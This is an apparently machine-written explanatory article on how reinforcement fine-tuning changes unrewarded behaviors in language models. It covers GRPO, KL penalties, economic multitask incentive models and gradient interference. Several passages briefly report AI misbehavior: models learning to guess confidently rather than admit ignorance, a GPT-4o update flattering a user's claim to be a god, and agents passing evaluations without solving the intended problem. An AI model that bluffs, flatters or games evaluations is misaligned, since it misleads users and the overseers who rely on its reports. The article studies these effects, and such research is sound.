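# Drift and degradation of unrewarded behaviors during reinforcement fine-tuning

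## Reinforcement fine-tuning and the behaviors its reward leaves out

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. The model responds to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where they can score an attempt. The reward covers only part of what a model does. A model that learns to solve more math problems also has a style of explanation, knowledge of historical facts, a tendency to refuse dangerous requests and some willingness to admit that it does not know something. Any of these may change during training, even though nobody intended to change them.

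The running example is an imaginary model of this kind, called the math model. It starts as a general assistant. Its developer then trains it only on math problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

### One step of training

A common algorithm for the job is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The word "policy" refers to the model considered as a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. A GRPO step begins with a single prompt, to which the current policy writes a whole group of responses. DeepSeek drew 64 for each question; suppose that the math model writes eight. Two end in the right answer and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, so the group's average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, and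 the difference is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm changes the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages that are larger in magnitude have a stronger effect. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

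The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that this division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and he describes a variant that omits it. Both versions limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Neither learns from a group whose responses all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens mostly on problems that are far too easy or far too hard.

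When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in a response. Suppose one of the two correct responses derives the answer in five tidy lines, while the other contradicts itself twice but still reaches the right number. Both have an advantage of +0.75, so the update reinforces every token of the contradictory response, just as it does for the tidy one. If one of the six incorrect responses explains the problem clearly and makes a mistake only in its last line, the update still discourages every token in it.

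### Sampled responses and fixed examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main alternative, trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses, the quantities that training tries to make small, side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

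In both, $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that response. Under SFT, the responses come from an outside source $\pi_\beta$, such as human writers or another model, and each has a weight of 1. Under reinforcement fine-tuning, they come from the model itself, and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. Training on responses the current model has just written is called on-policy training.

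SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning treat unrewarded behaviors differently. An SFT example specifies the whole response, including its tone, layout and wording, so training moves the model toward all of these whether or not the person who collected the examples cared about them, whereas a reward specifies only a score. However, on-policy training can work only with what the model already does at least occasionally, because an update cannot make a response more likely if it never appears in a sampled group.

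How much a reward leaves out depends on where it comes from. In training on preferences, people or other models compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its prediction becomes the reward. This reward depends on almost anything that swayed the judges, including tone and formatting. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the submitted code against tests. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It avoids the errors of a learned judge, at least when the check is sound, but a check of the final answer doesn't measure how the rest of the response reads.

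### Distance from the starting model

To say how much a policy has changed, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In a simplified example, a math model's solutions are either clear or terse, with half of each before training and 90 percent terse and 10 percent clear afterwards. With the trained model as $P$, the starting model as $Q$ and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51.

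So the order matters, and it matters most when a behavior is close to vanishing. If clear solutions fall to 1 percent, the figure with the trained model first rises only to 0.64, and in this example it can never pass ln 2, about 0.69. The figure with the starting model first rises to 1.61 and has no upper limit. Shenfeld and colleagues measure change with the starting model first. The usual brake on drift has the trained model first: it subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

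$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\right)$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference policy, usually the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Many later runs, including those of Shenfeld and colleagues, set it to zero. Two limits of the penalty are worth keeping in mind. It charges for helpful and harmful changes alike, and a developer computes it on the training prompts, so for the math model it registers a change in how the model solves equations and no change in what it would reply about the French Revolution.

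### Four standings

A behavior can relate to the reward in four ways, and which one applies depends as much on the training run as on the behavior.

Clarity, in the math model, is a matter of two ways of responding to a trained prompt that earn the same reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this formally. A reasoning model writes a text $z$ and then an answer $y$, and its expected reward depends only on the total probability of the correct answer:

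$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x)$$

The sum runs over all reasoning texts, so probability can move from one text to another that leads to the correct answer equally often without changing the reward. From this they prove that training on outcome reward alone allows the reasoning to move arbitrarily far from human language, whereas SFT, which has a fixed target, keeps the distance below a finite bound. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI observed a loss of clarity in practice, using models of the GPT-4 family, and reported it in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they trained a model on grade-school math for correct answers only, its accuracy rose, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate.

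The reward is neutral toward clarity only as long as clear and unclear solutions succeed equally often. If writing things out plainly helps a model catch its mistakes, clear responses receive more reward on average and training promotes them. But if the developer caps response length, and careful explanations hit the cap before they reach an answer, training discourages them. Finding out which of these happens in a given run requires measurement.

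Historical knowledge differs because the math model never trains on prompts about it, so no response about the French Revolution receives a score. Refusals also go unscored, since a collection of math problems contains no requests for help with a weapon. Such behaviors can change only because the weights that produce them also produce solutions to equations, and the change can be small. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on math questions using GRPO without a KL penalty. Its math improved, while its scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including a broad exam of academic knowledge, stayed nearly level. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open model he helped build, also kept its other abilities after a reinforcement stage that used only math prompts. *DeepSeekMath* reports gains even on benchmarks outside the training questions, but these also tested mathematics,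 so they provide little evidence about historical knowledge. None of these results concerns refusals.

The reward implicitly penalizes "I don't know." On a problem with a known answer, the phrase earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 1. In the group of eight above, an admission of ignorance would have had an advantage of −0.25. In a group with no correct responses, its advantage would have been zero, so it is never positive. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of up to 8 billion parameters with this kind of reward, though with an older algorithm than GRPO. All four became much less likely to admit ignorance on questions that have no answer. (They call such admissions refusals, but here "refusal" means declining a harmful request.) Their test also shows that a behavior can be penalized on one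 kind of prompt and degrade on another that is absent from training. The standard training set contained only answerable problems, so the penalty applied only to those. The damage they measured was on unanswerable questions, so it must have spread from the answerable ones.

A reward can also indirectly favor a behavior that nobody meant to encourage. It favors the math model's habit of always giving an answer, because a guess is sometimes right and a wrong guess is penalized no more than admitting uncertainty. A better-known case comes from preference rewards. Judges tend to like supportive and confident responses, and Lambert observes that preference data that overweights these qualities can reinforce agreement with the user over accuracy. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet.

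A behavior is unrewarded in the strict sense if its presence or absence makes no difference to the reward in training. Only clarity, historical knowledge and refusals meet this definition. Admitting ignorance and guessing do affect the reward, so a change in either is a result of the reward, even if the change is unwelcome. If a model becomes harder to follow and more prone to bluffing, the reward directly encouraged only the bluffing, though a user could easily take both for side effects of training.

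### Neglect and trade-off

When an unrewarded behavior weakens during reinforcement fine-tuning, the loss can be a trade-off or neglect. It is a trade-off if no policy that training could have reached keeps the behavior and earns as much reward. If such a policy was reachable but nothing in training steered toward it, the loss is neglect. Economists have a model of a related situation, in which a worker shifts effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. One open question is whether neglect in a language model is the same thing.

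A single loss can be partly a trade-off and partly neglect. For example, if the share of the math model's solutions that readers can follow falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the clearest reachable policy with the same accuracy scores 65 percent, then 15 points of the loss were necessary for that accuracy and 25 were avoidable. The comparison is limited to reachable policies because some conceivable policy pairs every correct answer with an excellent explanation, but a network of a given size and training budget may be unable to reach it. One example of a policy with equal reward and the behavior intact is enough to establish neglect, whereas establishing a trade-off requires a proof, or at least a serious search that finds no such policy.

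It is still unclear whether training a model to write clearly must reduce its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues trained a second version of their model to be correct and also to convince a smaller model that checked its solutions. It remained readable, but its accuracy fell between that of the starting model and that of the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall they call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) left a solver unchanged, trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check, and reports better legibility with no loss of accuracy. If that holds up, at least part of the tax came from the training method. So far, though, the evidence of better legibility is qualitative and includes no study of human readers, and a pair of models is not quite the single policy that the definition requires.

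Sullivan and Koller argue for a trade-off on general grounds, proving that any fixed limit on a model's distance from human language also limits the reward it can reach. But their measure of distance covers both the reasoning and the answer, and they grant that all of the necessary shift can be in the answers. A model that is merely surer of the right answer than human writers are has moved away from human language in this sense, though its prose may be as readable as before. They reply that if a right answer follows reasoning that would ordinarily lead to a wrong one, the meaning of the reasoning has changed. This reply is persuasive for problems that people cannot solve, but much less so for grade-school arithmetic.

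Adding a reward term for the neglected behavior has also had mixed results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement without first learning from worked examples, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, penalizing the mixing made the text more readable but the model less accurate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a smaller model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. In that case, adding a reward for consistency fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

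## The multitask incentive model and its prediction of neglect

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output. One example they discuss is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill tested material. Both sides could be right, because incentive pay affects how people divide their effort as well as how much they supply.

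### Effort on two tasks

In the multitask model, an agent (the teacher) chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost that depends on all of these efforts together. The principal (the school) observes performance on only one of the two tasks, with some error, and pays a wage that rises with the observed performance. The agent increases effort on each task until the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost, called the marginal cost. Two tasks are substitutes if work on one raises the marginal cost of work on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

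Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work willingly, without extra pay. Earlier models usually left this out, which made no difference when there was only one task. The assumption matters a great deal with two tasks, because rewarding the measured task can reduce effort on the unmeasured one only if people were already doing some of it willingly.

A small version of the model shows how the loss comes about. Imagine the math model as a worker who puts effort $e_1$ into correct answers, which earn pay, and $e_2$ into clear explanations, which do not. The worker maximizes

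$$a e_1 + b e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2k e_1 e_2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the rate of pay for answers, $b$ is the worker's own satisfaction in explaining things well, and $k$ measures how strongly the two efforts compete. The marginal cost of explaining is $e_2 + k e_1$, so when $k$ is positive, effort on answers makes explanations more costly. Setting each marginal cost equal to its benefit gives

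$$e_1 = \frac{a - kb}{1-k^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{b - ka}{1-k^2}$$

as long as neither effort is negative and $k$ lies between −1 and 1. With $b$ fixed at 1, the efforts are as follows.

| Pay for answers ($a$) | $k = 0.5$: answers, explanations | $k = 0$: answers, explanations | $k = -0.5$: answers, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1.33, 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
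| 1.5 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.5, 1 | 2.67, 2.33 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 3.33, 2.67 |

At $k = 0.5$, raising the pay for answers from 1 to 1.5 cuts the effort on explanations from 0.67 to 0.33, and a pay of 2 cuts it to zero. The worker enjoys explaining as much as before, but explaining now takes effort away from better-paid answers. At $k = 0$, the effort on explanations stays at 1 whatever the pay. At $k = -0.5$, paying for answers improves the explanations too, which could happen if writing out the steps helped the worker catch mistakes.

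Rearranging the condition for $e_2$ gives $e_2 = b - k e_1$, so each extra unit of effort on answers removes $k$ units from explanations. If the tasks do not compete for effort ($k = 0$), the model predicts no loss, even if the unmeasured task earns nothing and the pay for the measured one is very high. The need for competition is easy to overlook because Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly work with a special case in which the cost depends only on total effort ($k = 1$). They point out that this choice guarantees that higher pay for one task draws some attention away from the others. It is a natural assumption about a teacher with a fixed working day.

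### Weaker pay and separate jobs

An employer who cannot measure explanations cannot pay for them, but can make answers less lucrative. Suppose that a unit of effort on answers is worth $B_1$ to the employer and a unit on explanations $B_2$. In the example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the rate of pay that is best for employer and worker together becomes

$$a^* = \frac{B_1 - kB_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-k^2)}$$

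where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of error in the measurement. The denominator reflects an older reason for modest incentives: when measurement is poor, performance pay is partly a lottery, and workers dislike lotteries. The numerator subtracts the value of the explanations that extra effort on answers displaces. If measurement is perfect and both values are 2, the best rate is 2 at $k = 0$ but only 1 at $k = 0.5$. An automatic check of final answers is a very accurate measure of correctness, and the formula still recommends holding back if correctness competes with something the check leaves out.

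Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an extreme case in which a contractor is remodeling a house. Attention to detail is essential but can't be measured, while anyone can see whether the work finishes on time. If the contractor cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, any bonus for punctuality will lead them to put no effort into the details. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no incentives, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes that a contractor on a fixed sum will still do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks.

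Employers can also give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze two identical workers who share many small tasks, and find that one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should do those that are hardest to measure, with weak ones. This helps because tasks compete for effort only when the same person does them. Once someone else writes the explanations, paying for answers no longer draws effort away from explaining. The solver and translator described earlier resemble this arrangement. But some tasks can't be split this way, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a factory worker may always be able to work faster on an object by taking less care with it.

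A third remedy is to restrict the competing activity. An office that forbids personal phone calls lowers the opportunity cost of work without paying a bonus. On this account, rules should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure, and a salesperson on commission should have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

Most of the evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from contracts. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm used its own employees or independent representatives was how difficult it was to measure individual sales. One would expect these patterns if employers feared that strong incentives would divert effort, but the patterns don't show how much effort would move.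 Holmström's later advice, according to MIT Sloan, was "Don't incentivize competing tasks," which applies only where tasks compete.

### From tired workers to scarce resources

Neural networks don't get tired, so multitask models of AI usually assume that tasks compete for a limited resource instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, only some of which appear in the reward. Every attribute counts toward a constraint on which combinations are possible, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum.

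The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimizer reached a final state with some unrewarded attribute above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free room to raise a rewarded one, which would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of their values can sum to at most 100. If all four start at 5, their total is 20. If the system rewards only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero. The reward rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total across all four attributes falls from 20 to 14.1.

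The proof depends on the claim that lowering the unrewarded attribute frees some room. If diversity used no room, lowering it would not allow more revenue. The reward would then be the same at every level of diversity, and the theorem would no longer determine whether diversity fell or stayed where it was.

A version with effort is closer to the original multitask model. An AI system divides a budget $B$ among several qualities of its work, so that

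$$\sum_i e_i \le B$$

Quality $i$ has importance $w_i$ to the user, and if the evaluation covers it, a weight $r_i$ in the reward. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the reward, rather than the user's interests, governs the system's behavior. A distortion index then compares the weight that the system effectively gives each quality with the weight that the user gives it:

$$D_i = \frac{\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i}{w_i} \;\text{ if evaluated}, \qquad D_i = 1-\lambda \;\text{ if not}$$

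Suppose each quality improves with effort at a steeply diminishing rate, so that the first bit of effort on any quality is always worthwhile. Then, if $\lambda$ and the reward weights are positive, every unevaluated quality receives less effort than the user would want.

The last step of the argument uses the budget, $B$. The system divides its effort so that a little more would be equally valuable to it on every quality. Since unevaluated qualities have the lowest index, any one of them could receive its ideal amount of effort only if the other unevaluated qualities received at least theirs and every evaluated quality received more than its ideal. But the ideal amounts already add up to $B$, so the total would exceed the budget. Every unevaluated quality must therefore receive less than its ideal amount.

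Without a shared budget, explanations can still be neglected, but raising the reward for answers no longer makes the neglect worse. Suppose answers and explanations are equally important, with $w = 1$ for both, a budget of 2, $\lambda = 0.5$ and quality growing with the logarithm of effort. The user would want 1 unit of effort on each. If only answers earn reward, with a weight of 2, the indices are 1.5 for answers and 0.5 for explanations, and the efforts equal the indices. Raising the reward weight to 4 reduces the effort on explanations to 0.33. If a separate penalty of 1 per unit of effort replaces the shared budget, the ideal is still 1 unit on each, but explanations receive 0.5 units whether the reward weight is 2 or 4.

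The remaining shortfall comes from the assumption, expressed by $\lambda$, that attending to the reward displaces half of the system's concern for explanations, rather than from competition. If that concern is not reduced, as the worker's satisfaction $b$ was not, the effort on explanations returns to 1. The predicted neglect therefore depends on a shared budget and a displaced motive as well as on incomplete evaluation.

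Economists often treat consumers as if they solved optimization problems, without believing that they literally do, and judge the theory by its predictions. The multitask model could be defended in the same way, without claiming that a network literally has a budget or chooses how to allocate it. This defense is reasonable for the assumption of maximization, since reinforcement fine-tuning does move a policy toward higher reward. But assuming a budget also means assuming that some combinations of behaviors are impossible. If a network of the same size could gain just as much skill at math while keeping all its historical knowledge, treating it as if it had to choose would give the wrong prediction.

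Some AI systems do face a literal budget. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents split computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The two uses always add up to the total, so diverting capacity reduces the firm's income. This is a sensible description of processors, which cannot run two jobs with the same cycles, but it less clearly describes what training does to a network's weights.

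In the math model, whether an unrewarded behavior competes with the rewarded one for a limited resource probably depends on the behavior. A cap on response length makes clarity and correctness compete for tokens. Historical knowledge is used on other prompts, so it doesn't compete for those tokens. It does share the network's weights, but that doesn't mean the weights are in short supply. Refusing a dangerous request usually takes fewer tokens than fulfilling it. Even when a resource is limited, not every behavior necessarily draws on it at the margin, and some behaviors may support each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), drawing on the multitask literature, notes that effort on one task can raise or lower the marginal cost of another.

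### What the model predicts about training

When behaviors compete, the multitask model predicts that erosion grows with the strength of the incentive. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the equivalent of higher pay is giving the reward more weight relative to whatever else holds the policy in place. Halving the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ has this effect. Doubling every reward may not, because the original version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the change. If a run has neither a penalty nor a second reward term, there is nothing to compare the incentive's strength against, and the nearest substitute is how much training has raised the reward.

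The model also predicts that every loss comes with a gain elsewhere. In the worked example, explanations lose $k$ units of effort for each unit that answers gain. With pay at 1.5 and $k = 0.5$, if an employer kept effort on explanations at 0.67 instead of 0.33, effort on answers would fall from 1.33 to 1.17. A human worker could in principle keep both up by accepting more strain, but a fixed budget rules that out. So if the math model's explanations became hard to follow for this reason, making them clear again within the same budget should reduce its accuracy somewhat.

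A teacher who gives up creative writing to prepare students for a test is neglecting it in the ordinary sense. Under the definitions given earlier, though, the loss is a trade-off because it makes higher test scores possible. The multitask model is therefore a theory of trade-offs rather than of neglect as defined here.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a worst case close to neglect, in which a system could destroy a great deal of something unrewarded for a negligible gain in reward. They observe that the only safe response would be to switch the system off at once. To get a more useful result, they assume that optimization is "efficient", so that a recommendation system reduces diversity only when doing so increases revenue or engagement. This may be a fair assumption about an optimizer that wastes nothing, but applied to reinforcement fine-tuning, it would exclude neglect from the start.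 If the math model's clarity kept falling long after its accuracy had leveled off, or if a developer could restore clarity without losing any accuracy, competition for a scarce resource would be a poor explanation of the loss.

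## Interference: how training on one prompt changes the answer to another

A model can lose a skill even when that skill doesn't compete with any other. The math model's skills share weights, so an update that improves its algebra also changes its answers about history. Researchers call this effect interference, and it can improve or degrade other skills.

### The effect of one update

Suppose a training step uses a single response $y$ to prompt $x$, with advantage $A$. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ for the step size, the new weights are

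$$\theta_{new} = \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$ is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the log-probability of $y$ rises as that weight increases. Any other response $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$ has a gradient of its own. When the step is small, each weight changes the log-probability of $y'$ by the distance the weight moved, multiplied by its entry in the gradient of $y'$. Adding up these contributions gives

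$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\cdot \nabla \log \pi(y'\mid x')$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) states this formula for RLVR, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. Ren and Sutherland's earlier version, for fine-tuning in general, has the gradient of the training loss in place of the advantage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies that version to models that refuse harmless requests.

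Reinforcing $y$ makes $y'$ more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. A negative advantage reverses both effects, and a full batch adds one such term for every sampled response. For the trained response, the inner product is the squared length of its own gradient, which is never negative. A small step therefore always moves that response in the intended direction, but it can move other responses either way.

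The only reward in the formula is the one inside $A$, which belongs to the trained prompt. The formula does not depend on whether $y'$ is a good answer, so it applies in the same way to true and false statements about the French Revolution. This also holds under Adam, the optimizer that most runs use in some form, although Adam rescales the step for each weight, which makes the inner product a weighted one.

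### A model with two weights

A model with two weights can show how this causes a loss. Each prompt has two numerical features. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score $s$, and answers correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The trained prompt has features (1, 0), the untrained prompt has features (−0.5, 1), and the weights start at (0, 2).

| Weights | Success on the trained prompt | Success on the untrained prompt |
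|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), before training | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (3, 2), after training | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| (3, 3.5), an alternative | 0.95 | 0.88 |

At the start, a correct answer to the trained prompt has an advantage of +0.5 and the gradient (0.5, 0). A correct answer to the untrained prompt has the gradient (−0.06, 0.12), so the inner product is about −0.03. With a group of one correct and one incorrect answer, a step size of 1 and an update averaged over the group, the first weight moves from 0 to 0.25. This raises the success rate on the trained prompt from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowers it on the untrained prompt from 0.881 to 0.867. The formula predicts that the log-probability of a correct answer to the untrained prompt changes by −0.015, and the actual change is −0.016.

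Further steps take the first weight to 3. The second weight never moves, because the trained prompt's second feature is zero and so the reward doesn't depend on that weight. If the second weight had risen to 3.5, the model would have earned the same reward and kept its success on the untrained prompt. Losing that success therefore earned no extra reward, which makes it neglect under the definitions given earlier. If the run had also occasionally rewarded correct answers to the untrained prompt, it would have pushed the second weight up.

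Freezing the second weight at 2 turns the same loss into a trade-off, since every gain on the trained prompt then makes performance on the other prompt worse. The inner product is −0.03 in both cases, because the two gradients overlap only in the first weight. So we can tell from a negative inner product that an update does harm, but not whether the harm was necessary. A large network has billions of weights, so it is plausible, though not certain, that some of them could do what the second weight does here.

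If the untrained prompt instead had features (0.5, 1), the same training would raise its success from 0.88 to 0.97, and with (0, 1) its success would not change. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learns to act in one room and then in a second. Learning the second room damaged performance in the first when a neural network represented both, but not when each room had entirely separate features, as in the (0, 1) case. Separate features would also prevent anything learned in one room from helping in the other. *POPE* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in language models, where the sharing that carries skill between related problems can hinder learning on unrelated ones.

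Interference can have either sign, but it causes losses on average, partly because a strong skill has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose training is equally likely to raise or lower the untrained prompt's score by 1.5. A success rate of 0.88 then becomes either 0.97 or 0.62, for an average of 0.80. For a weak skill, a success rate of 0.12 becomes either 0.38 or 0.03, and the average rises to 0.20. Undirected changes therefore tend to make a model worse at what it does well and to produce occasional successes at what it does badly.

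### Interference between math problems

Training a real model on one problem at a time shows interference most directly. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text, on three math problems in succession. They sampled 16 responses to each of 28 problems, and the number of correct responses rose from 37 to 128 out of 448. The three trained problems could account for at most 48 of the 91 additional correct responses, so at least 43 came from problems the model had not trained on.

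Results were more mixed for Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model Cui and colleagues trained. After it was trained on two problems in succession, its accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.0 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, but fell from 16.7 to 6.7 percent on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop is a difference of three problems and may be chance. The average over four benchmarks fell only from 40.1 to 39.0 percent. Gains and losses can largely cancel out in a general score, so a steady score on a broad benchmark during training may hide losses.

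Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary RLVR runs, training Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 math problems. Inner products between gradients take a lot of compute at this size, so they measured the resulting changes directly. They sampled four responses to each training prompt from the starting model and tracked the probability of the correct ones, which declined over training. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks improved, but Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, fell below the starting model's level after about 300 steps.

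A fall in the probability of old solutions is weak evidence of lost skill on its own, because the model may have switched to another correct solution. Pass@256 is better evidence because it counts any correct solution. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Pass@128 fell more when negative interference between two stages of training was stronger. However, both measures depend on the probability of correct solutions to the same test problems, so we would expect some correlation whatever the cause.

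They attribute much of the decline to on-policy sampling. The model samples many correct responses to problems it already solves often, and training reinforces them. It may sample none for a problem it rarely solves, which then has no updates of its own to offset interference from the others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model became able to solve some that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but could no longer solve others that it had been able to solve. It also lost the ability to solve some of the newly solvable problems between the second and the twentieth pass through the training data.

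Interference between subjects is harder to trace. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) measured the angle between the gradients for math and question answering while a model trained on several subjects together. The gradients stayed nearly perpendicular, which to first order means almost no interference, yet math performance later fell. The paper infers that the conflict is confined to particular parts of the network, so a measurement over all the weights misses it. Alternatively, a slightly negative inner product between the gradients could add up over many steps, or an average over all math prompts could hide large drops in performance on some of them. Under any of these explanations, a near-zero inner product does not show that training on one subject will leave performance on the other intact.

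### When every sampled answer is correct

Training on other prompts can also change the answers to a prompt that is itself in the training set. When all the responses in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In the two-weight model, a trained prompt with a success rate of 0.95 produces eight correct answers out of eight about two-thirds of the time. In those steps, updates from other prompts continue to change the weights it depends on, and its own reward does nothing to counteract them.

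Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, measured how accurately a model answers such mastered prompts one training step later. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on batches of 128 math prompts with 16 responses to each. After every step, they retested the updated model on the prompts it had answered correctly 16 times out of 16 one step earlier. They did not use these extra responses for training. Mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch, and accuracy on them one step later was about 95 percent.

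They interpret the missing 5 percent as skill lost in a single update, but some of it probably comes from how the prompts were selected. A prompt with a true success rate of 95 percent has a 44 percent chance of yielding 16 correct responses in a row. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, prompts that yielded 16 in a row would average 94 percent on a second try even if the model had not changed. Liao and colleagues report that success rates cluster near 0 and 1. An unchanged model would then score somewhat higher than 94 percent, so real drift may explain part of the drop. Sampling the old model again on the same prompts would have shown how much.

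They also tried penalizing any update that changed a token's log-probability by more than 0.01, but only on mastered prompts. Accuracy on these prompts still dipped after each step, but less erratically, and its low points were higher. The penalty by itself also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0 to 44.2 percent. Protecting mastered prompts evidently did not hold back learning elsewhere, as one would expect if the lost skill had not been increasing reward.

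Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tracked the gains and losses over a longer period. They call the combination correct-set turnover, because the set of problems a model can solve keeps changing even when its size stays the same. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with GRPO on problems that combine images and text. Accuracy on held-out problems leveled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. This number somewhat overstates the loss, because a problem counts as once solved even if the model got it right by a lucky guess.

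In a second run, they set aside about 2 percent of the training prompts to review ones the model had already mastered. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21 percent), the model gave at least one wrong answer. The selection effect applies here too, because the original test of mastery used only eight responses. To avoid it, they ran a controlled comparison from the same saved copy of the model, reviewing the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. When the delayed review began, the model that had waited was less reliable on these prompts than the one that had reviewed them immediately, and the gap grew with the delay. Sampling luck cannot explain the gap because it affects both arms equally, but the gap could still reflect the benefit of extra practice as well as decay without it.

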